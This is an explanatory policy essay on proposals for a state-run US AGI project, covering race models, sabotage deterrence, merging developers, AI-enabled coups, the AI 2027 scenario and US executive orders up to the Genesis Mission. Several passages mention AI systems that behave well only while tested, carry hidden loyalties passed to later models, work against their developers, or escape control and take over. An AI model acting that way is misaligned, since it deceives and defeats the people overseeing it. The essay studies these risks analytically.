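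The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that it was. The commission's report described Chinese state investment in AI and the Chinese military's interest in it, but identified no government programme to reach AGI first. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, in The Decoder, quotes the report's judgment that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. That judgment covered critical technologies in general, and a country can be strong in batteries or drones without trying to build AGI.

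Kuiken's reason for the proposal was that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". This was true of several companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had named AGI as its goal and released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025. But a company's ambition is weak evidence of what its government is doing, and Chinese policy put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy than on building AGI.

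Roosevelt also acted on incomplete evidence when he began the atomic bomb project, but he was responding to a specific danger, and British scientists had calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. The commission had no comparable estimate of what it would take to build AGI or how soon China could build it.

### Money is no longer the constraint

The Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year, according to Stine's report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). That share of GDP was about $122 billion in mid-2025, by Berg and Ho's calculation in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025).

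Private companies have far exceeded that. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the capital spending that the four largest investors planned for 2026, as they stated it in October:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The four companies' total for the year is about six times the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year, and roughly 2.4 percent of GDP on the figures Berg and Ho used. The companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September alone. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times that of two years earlier.

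The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort. Most of the money goes to AI, but not all of it, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* in International Business Times. Some of it pays for buildings and machines outside the United States. Much of the computing power serves customers using existing models, while the Manhattan Project spent everything on one goal. But even if only a fifth of the money went into developing new models, that fifth would be a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project's spending was in the 1940s.

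A state that wants faster progress must therefore offer something other than money. The most obvious contribution is to pool the chips, since they belong to rival companies and no single training run can use them all. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could have done a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

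Berg and Ho estimate this figure in two ways. They first suppose that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8 percent of GDP, the same share as NASA's entire budget at its peak. At expected chip prices, this would buy enough computing power for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. They then suppose that the project gathers the AI chips that would be in the United States anyway, equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the time. A 100-day run on these chips would perform about 3 × 10^29 calculations.

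Pooling computing power would give the project four to five times as much as the largest private developer had. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would save roughly a year. The $244 billion now looks modest because the four companies plan to spend about three times as much in 2026 without a national project.

The government could also help with electricity. A cluster of this size would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think planned gas plants could supply it if the government put the project's orders first under the Defense Production Act. They also suggest that the government could use the act to requisition power from nearby plants, but the act's requisition title lapsed in 1953.

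Pooling would also be expensive for the companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other businesses, so gathering their chips for one training run would mean breaking or delaying those contracts. More chips would not speed up every stage of the work, because developers test a new design at small scale before trying it at a larger one, and these tests have to happen in sequence.

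Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that began after the 1973 oil crisis, which had several conflicting goals and depended on commercial buyers. Most observers consider the energy research less successful. AI already has plenty of buyers, but people disagree about what would count as AGI, so it might be hard to tell when a project had finished. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the goal of American leadership in AGI but prefer Apollo as a model because it involved the whole of society. Following that model would broaden the effort but would not settle what the project was supposed to deliver.

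### How a race can make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses its safety effort, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

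The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When *µ* is close to 0, almost any team can win by being reckless, and nobody takes precautions in equilibrium (a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own).

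When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, this gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both are completely safe. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 percent to about 55 percent, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent (0.55 × 0.9).

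When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), here *x*/2. A weak team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because cutting safety gives it the best chance of winning, while a strong team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The more capable team always wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

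If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. The leader sets its safety at 0.3, because its rival could then overtake it only by abandoning safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. The stronger team still wins, but with a 70 percent risk of disaster. Across all possible leads, the average risk is 42 percent.

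The formulas give these risks of disaster for *µ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals raise the risk here because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and a team that will probably lose gives up little by making its own victory less safe. But more rivals can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak and desperate.

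Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More information increases the risk in the cases above, but when enmity and *µ* are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead allows more caution. In the model, the winner takes the fewest precautions when the competitors are level, and the commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck". But the model assumes there is a race. An American project could add more risk than its lead removed if it persuaded China to start its own project or made the two governments more hostile to each other.

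Its exact percentages depend on strong assumptions. It assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, feels the same enmity towards every other team, and chooses its safety level once, without being able to watch its rivals and adjust or sign an agreement. It also assumes that the team with even the narrowest lead wins everything, and that safety always slows a team down, although in practice some safety work makes a product more useful.

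Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this last assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where a lead improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also found that rivals take more risks when they learn they are close together and can take fewer when they learn they are far apart, and that the second effect is sometimes larger. Good intelligence about Chinese AI could therefore make the United States more or less cautious, depending on what it showed.

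### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (around the end of 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over all others, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and racing would leave less time to learn how to control it. A government that did control it might no longer need the consent of its citizens.

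They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to keep an agreement as long as it believes the other will keep it too. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by breaking the agreement whatever the other does.

Whether a government races to build superintelligence can depend on how large it thinks the dangers are. Suppose it values an agreement not to build superintelligence at 60, safe control of its own superintelligence at 100, and any other outcome at 0. If it thinks that breaking the agreement carries a 20 percent chance of losing control of the system and, separately, a 30 percent chance that its rival attacks in time to stop it, breaking the agreement is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56, so it keeps the agreement. If it thinks each chance is only half as large, breaking the agreement is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.85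 = 76.5, so it races.

Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on leaders believing both that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful and that pursuing it would be very dangerous. A president could easily believe the first and doubt the second. Supporters of a race can also reply that even in a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Aschenbrenner thinks that neither side could ever be sure of the other, because a secret effort would be too rewarding.

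That reply is strongest if a small, hidden group could build superintelligence, and weaker if the work needs millions of chips and several gigawatts of electricity. Foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a project that large, so verification would be difficult but not hopeless. Aschenbrenner expects a training cluster that costs a trillion dollars, which fits poorly with his confidence that a country could race in secret.

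### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt returned to the question in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang. Two months earlier, Wang had urged Trump in a newspaper advertisement to win the "AI War". The three now argued against a Manhattan Project for AI, because it assumed that China would do nothing while the United States gained permanent dominance or lost control of the technology.

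*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and it calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb the data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper recommends that governments make the threat explicit, keep data centres away from cities and eventually let each other inspect AI projects. It also recommends that they keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists, and continue to invest in their own chip production and military use of AI.

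The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but three analysts at the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge how close the rival is. It would lose its chance if it waited too long, and might start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acted too early.

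The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. A country can rebuild a data centre, and copies of a model's weights may survive elsewhere. If developers find ways to train strong models with less computing power, attackers will have fewer obvious targets. The threat of sabotage could also encourage countries to bury data centres or spread them out, which would make sabotage and inspection harder.

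Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of these criticisms in September 2025. They argued that deterrence often works without an exact red line, since a state that does not know where the line is has a reason to stay well short of it. They also thought that spies and employees would reveal a serious attempt at superintelligence, because it would need large facilities and many people. Their reply addresses the worry about detection better than the worry about escalation. A government that considers a rival's project a threat to its survival may well bomb it, but the rival may then treat the bombing as the start of a war.

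A central project would be more exposed to such an attack than several private ones. Berg and Ho's calculation assumes a single site because they wanted to test the hardest case for electricity supply. A 7.4-gigawatt site would be visible from space, and destroying it could stop the whole national effort. Spreading the work across many sites would protect it better, but the government would then have to secure all of them against the spies Aschenbrenner wanted the project to keep out.

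## 2024 to 2025: one state-run project or several private ones

A government might merge the leading AI developers into one project so that it had one dangerous project to monitor and guard instead of five, even if it had no wish to race anyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined what such a merger would change in the United States and allied countries in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but added that it could easily be wrong and that the quality of the management or regulation would matter more than the number of projects.

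### Racing at home and abroad

A single project would have no American competitor, so its managers would have less reason to skip a safety test in order to finish first. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk of disaster. Forethought accepts the point but expects only a modest benefit, because teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulators could restrain separate companies without merging them. Companies also have some reasons to compete on safety. They can look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and attract customers with a safer product. But a safer product attracts customers only if they can tell it is safer. They will notice if a chatbot insults them, but they won't notice if it behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

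Supporters of a merger can also argue that having fewer projects lowers the chance that any of them fails. Suppose each project has an independent 5 percent chance of building a system that escapes human control. With five projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. That figure is too high if the companies use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. The argument also assumes that the merged project would be as careful as each company, although no competitor would be checking its work.

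Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up the work, and a longer lead would give the United States time to pause later and check a dangerous system. But a merged project might lose time to bureaucracy and try fewer ideas, and China might merge its own developers in response. Nobody has good estimates of these effects, but suppose pooling saves the United States twelve months and bureaucracy adds four. The US lead grows by eight months if China does nothing, but shrinks by two if China gains ten months from its own merger.

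Forethought thinks China would probably speed up, which would cancel much of the benefit. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Germany did not react this way to the Manhattan Project because it did not know the project's scale, but a government could hardly merge some of the world's largest companies in secret. A president who had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically harder to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

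### Guarding the weights

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, a larger security budget and closer help from the intelligence agencies. Forethought therefore expects that the project's model weights would be harder to steal if thieves tried no harder than before. But thieves probably would try harder, and they might start before the defences were ready. One very large project could also be more exposed than several small ones, because every extra building and employee gives a spy another way in.

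How much a merger would protect the weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Better defences would stop many criminals and smaller states. But China has skilled spies and would want a national project's weights even more than a private company's, so a merger might do little to keep it out.

Some security weaknesses would remain whether the state ran one project or companies ran several. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could tamper with. It also says that foreign powers have probably penetrated the leading AI companies already, and that the country must fix its security problems with or without a national project.

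The government could instead protect several companies at once, by lending them experts or by making strict security a condition of training large models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the federal government has classified intelligence, cybersecurity expertise and secure computing environments that no company can replicate. OpenAI has an interest in receiving this help while remaining private, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. The risk of theft would be a reason to merge the companies only if they could not be secure enough separately, even with this help. Forethought lists that possibility among the ways its conclusion could be wrong, and says it lacks expertise in security.

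Government control wouldn't guarantee secrecy either. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, and Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA. Strict secrecy also drives away researchers who want to publish or who object to military work, and clearance rules may exclude foreigners. A government can employ foreign scientists on secret work when it wants to, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, where refugees were among the most important physicists. But those refugees were helping to fight Hitler and had few other places to do such work, while an AI researcher who dislikes a state project can join a company abroad.

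### Who controls the project

Supporters of state control can make a serious argument that an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how to use a technology that could endanger everyone. But putting the president in charge of a project does not automatically give voters control over it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project before it had spent most of its money. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 improved oversight by requiring the new commission to keep a congressional committee fully informed. Public ownership of shares, which President Trump suggested in 2026, would give voters or Congress a say over the models only if the law attached that power to the shares.

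Forethought expects a merger to concentrate power. The merged project would control more resources than any one company, and it would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its mistakes or abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best models. Competing companies tend to offer better products sooner and at lower prices, which gives the rest of society access to the technology. Finally, the project would become closely tied to the White House, because a president can give close attention to one project but not to ten.

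A law could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project could ignore such rules once it was powerful enough, or officials could repeal them. By contrast, a company that stops selling good products loses money to its rivals, whatever officials decide. Forethought had seen no plan with strong enough safeguards. Its argument is weaker if one private company would pull far ahead anyway, because a merger would then concentrate power only a little further.

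### How AI could make a coup easier

A leader who tries to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and within hours lawmakers had voted to end it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with machines that do not refuse orders.

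The most open way to do this is to build AI systems that obey one person. A head of state could have military robots and automated agencies follow his orders, even illegal ones. State control of AI development makes this easier because a president, unlike the head of a private company, already commands the army and could claim the same authority over a government project.

A developer could also give a system a hidden loyalty to a particular person. The system would pass its tests and behave normally until that person needed it. If it helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the government might then install those models in its own weapons. With several private companies, more executives could try this, but more outside experts could also examine a suspicious model, and a government that bought from all the companies would not depend entirely on any one.

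Exclusive access is a third danger. A small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, break into computers, influence the public or design weapons. Companies with close rivals have a reason to sell their best models fairly soon, which a state-run project without rivals would lack, and its officials could cite national security to justify keeping the models secret. But a private company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, so competition offers much less protection when one company has a long lead.

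Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to forbid their systems to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest models with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for official use of AI, supervise frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A government that had merged its country's developers into one could not buy from several domestic suppliers. Sharing models widely also conflicts with keeping them secure, although a developer can let outsiders use a model on its own servers without giving them the weights.

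The argument assumes AI that can do most of the work of an army or a government without human help, and that obeys the people who control it. If the AI remains unreliable, a plotter will still need human supporters. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter might use unreliable systems anyway. The plotter would have to give them a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to check them, so a system with aims of its own could take control.

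Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is one reason it worries more about concentrated power. Someone who thought the risk was 50 percent might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for a single project that was slower and more careful. But if a coup also makes it easier for AI to take over, concentrating power increases the risk this person most wants to avoid.

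### Whether a merger is inevitable

Some people who share these worries still favour a merger, because they think it will happen anyway and want to design it well. One reason they give is that eventually only one project might be able to afford to train the best models. Forethought replies that the market can support two projects if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training cost $500 billion and the market was worth $1.2 trillion, two developers could share the sales equally and each make a profit of $100 billion.

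Another reason is that the first company to automate AI research might improve its models so fast that nobody could catch up. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this through outside supervision, or by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips. Selling weights would leave more copies of powerful models for spies to steal.

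The government will almost certainly want a large role, but it could work through contracts and partnerships. In a workshop described in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led project, defined as one in which the government decides when to start and stop training and acquires the finished model for its own purposes. Such a project would involve a takeover, though not necessarily nationalization. Assuming that an American developer was the first to build a specified level of advanced AI by 2035, participants gave an average chance of 34 percent that a government-led project would build it. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants' 90 percent confidence intervals ran on average from 11 to 61 percent.

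### A takeover in fiction

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a government might take control of AI development step by step. In February 2027, the US president considers nationalizing OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI development. His advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he adds security requirements to the company's defense contract instead. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's latest model soon afterwards, and the government places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

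Two of the next four steps also rely on the contract:

| Date in the scenario | What the government does | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Requires security clearances for everyone working on the models | Contract | The company loses foreign staff and people whose views officials distrust |
| August 2027 | Wiretaps employees to find spies | None stated; normally a court order | Officials need evidence against each person |
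| October 2027 | Sets up a committee of company and government representatives to manage OpenBrain jointly | An amendment to the contract | OpenBrain must agree to share control |
| November 2027 | Closes the AGI projects of five rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain | Defense Production Act and a deal with the companies | The act contains no clear power to force such a sale |

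The joint committee is formed after a leak to the press that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its developers. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and the government merges the industry to keep its lead over China.

The contract steps are fairly plausible because OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the president. The November sale, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, is much harder to believe. Other American companies hold about 50 percent beforehand, so they give up three-fifths of their computing power, including computers that real companies would need to serve paying customers. *AI 2027* concedes in a note that forcing unwilling chief executives to give up their data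 centres would be a political and legal nightmare. In the scenario, the chief executives agree in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project.

Without that agreement, the president would have to rely on a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act, since the act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the act may let the executive branch bring AGI development under its direct control. A president might try to do this by allocating all new AI chips to one project, which would stop everyone else from training frontier models without a formal ban. Such an order would go far beyond the government's recent uses of the allocation power, which restricted sales of masks and scrap metal.

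The scenario also depends on OpenBrain being clearly ahead. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later observed in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of that year. In its new scenario, two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. The government would then have no obvious reason to give everyone's computers to OpenBrain, and the rivals would have less reason to agree to it.

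After the merger in *AI 2027*, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and as many officials, including the president. All members must approve changes to the rules the AI follows, and each can read records of the others' requests to it. These safeguards would make it harder for one member to plot alone but would not stop the members from acting together, because no judge or member of Congress sits on the committee.

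### Consortia and an international project

A government could also centralise only part of AI development. Forethought suggests a central project that does only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep much of the benefit of pooling chips and still give customers a choice of suppliers. It would reduce the danger of exclusive access but not remove it, because whoever ran the project would still control its most capable model.

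The companies could also keep training their own models but need approval from a central body before building a much more capable one. This would slow a domestic race without giving one organization control of all the computing power. The body would need staff who understood the models and were independent of the companies, and it could still be too strict or too lenient.

Public–private consortia usually have narrower aims. The legal publication Lawfare cites Congress's funding of SEMATECH as a precedent and asks Congress to support AI research through an existing national programme. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a consortium to develop ways of verifying how people use AI hardware. The consortium, led jointly by a federal AI testing centre and industry, would coordinate construction of a data centre whose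 activity outsiders could fully verify. Companies would keep their models and customers, as SEMATECH's members kept their factories, so a consortium like this would do little to stop them racing. However, it could make an agreement to slow down easier to enforce.

An international project would divide control among governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea, although Forethought describes the series as unfinished and does not plan to continue it. The series' note *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively supports such a project and includes a draft treaty. In an interview for Forethought, Rose Hadshar compares a project led by the United Nations with ones led by a single government, private companies or a coalition of countries. The interview also covers Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a possible model for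 treating AGI as commercial infrastructure.

Intelsat began in 1964. Its member countries shared the costs and voted in proportion to their investment. An American company, Comsat, held about 61 percent at first, and later rules limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. A similar AGI project would give American allies a reason to contribute money and chip-making equipment, and their votes could make it harder for a president to misuse the technology. However, more governments would need to share secrets, and decisions could take longer. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AGI coalition that excluded China could likewise fail to end the most dangerous race.

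## 2023 to January 2026: from reporting rules to orders to accelerate

Between October 2023 and January 2026, the US government did not merge the country's AI developers or take over any of them. Presidents and cabinet secretaries acted mostly through executive orders and memoranda. These bind federal agencies, but they can impose duties on private companies only if a law passed by Congress allows it. Officials wrote more and more about a race for AI dominance, but very few of their documents required companies to do anything.

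### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave work to agencies, but section 4.2 reached companies directly, because Biden based it on the power to demand information in the Defense Production Act (DPA). The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company had to report:

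- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to cover biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

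The Commerce Department could decide which models and clusters counted. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10^20 calculations per second in one data centre, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. A cluster just large enough to report could train a model to the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

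The order gave the government visibility only, so a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model.

Critics thought the DPA was the wrong law for this. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasted the act's purpose, national defense, with the concerns about discrimination and job losses behind the order. That objection is fairly weak against section 4.2 itself, because the section dealt with weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights, and the act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure. The critics had a better case on the kind of information the government wanted, because officials normally use this power to check industrial capacity, and a test for dangerous behaviour reveals little about that. No court ruled on the question.

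The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun compelling reports, and that September the department proposed making them quarterly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

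### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's order had also called for a separate policy on AI in defense and intelligence. He signed it on 24 October 2024. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he warned that a government that failed to act "with responsible speed" risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". The memorandum set dozens of tasks, most of them with deadlines:

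| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and the director of national intelligence | Set up a working group on buying AI | 23 November 2024 |
| Chief AI officers of the security agencies | Form a coordination group | 8 December 2024 |
| National Security Agency | Be able to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities | 21 February 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Test at least two frontier models before release, if companies agreed | 22 April 2025 |
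| Heads of departments that use AI in security systems | Issue rules for using it | 22 April 2025 |
| Working group on buying AI | Recommend faster purchasing rules | 22 May 2025 |

Biden left office 88 days after he signed the memorandum, so only the first two of these fell due while he was president.

Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but he required each one to have a chief AI officer and a governance board. A companion framework had to list prohibited uses and set minimum safeguards, such as testing, staff training and human oversight, for "high-impact" uses. Agencies could waive some of these safeguards, but they had to list their high-impact systems every year.

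The memorandum did not require AI companies to do anything. For instance, the Energy Department had to finish its first check of a model for nuclear risks within 30 days of receiving it, but no company had to provide one. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new directive said the old one imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

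### Removing barriers

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the period when the administration gave technology firms a relatively free hand.

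The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It proposed faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, wider use of AI in government and tighter enforcement of chip export controls. A recommendation has no legal force until an agency or Congress acts on it. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of the plan. They covered data-centre permits, AI exports, and political bias in the models agencies buy.

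The plan also recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. Companies would agree to the terms in advance, as airlines do in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, so the government would not have to argue over the DPA's allocation power during a war. This proposal comes closer than any other in the plan to giving the state command over private computing power.

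In December 2025, Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so developers still had to obey those laws unless a court or Congress intervened.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the order that came closest to a national AI project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is meant to use AI for scientific research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. Unlike the project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed a year earlier, it is not meant to build AGI.

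The energy secretary is responsible for the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs it day to day. The order required the department to build a shared platform that connects its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge.

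Companies take part by agreement. The department has partnered with Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). They supply computing power and models, and can gain access to federal data and laboratories after security checks. Trump let the energy secretary decide who would own the resulting inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments.

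The order provided no money. It depends on existing budgets and on what Congress approves, yet it gives Congress no formal role, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) pointed out. By November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. "We are limited by funding", Gil told FedScoop. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November 2026 offered at most $467.8 million for work related to Genesis.

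It is hard to tell how much of the agencies' $5 billion is new. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden science official, said Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for the rest. Decades of the foundation's grants helped produce modern AI, so a cut that large could slow the field the mission is meant to speed up.

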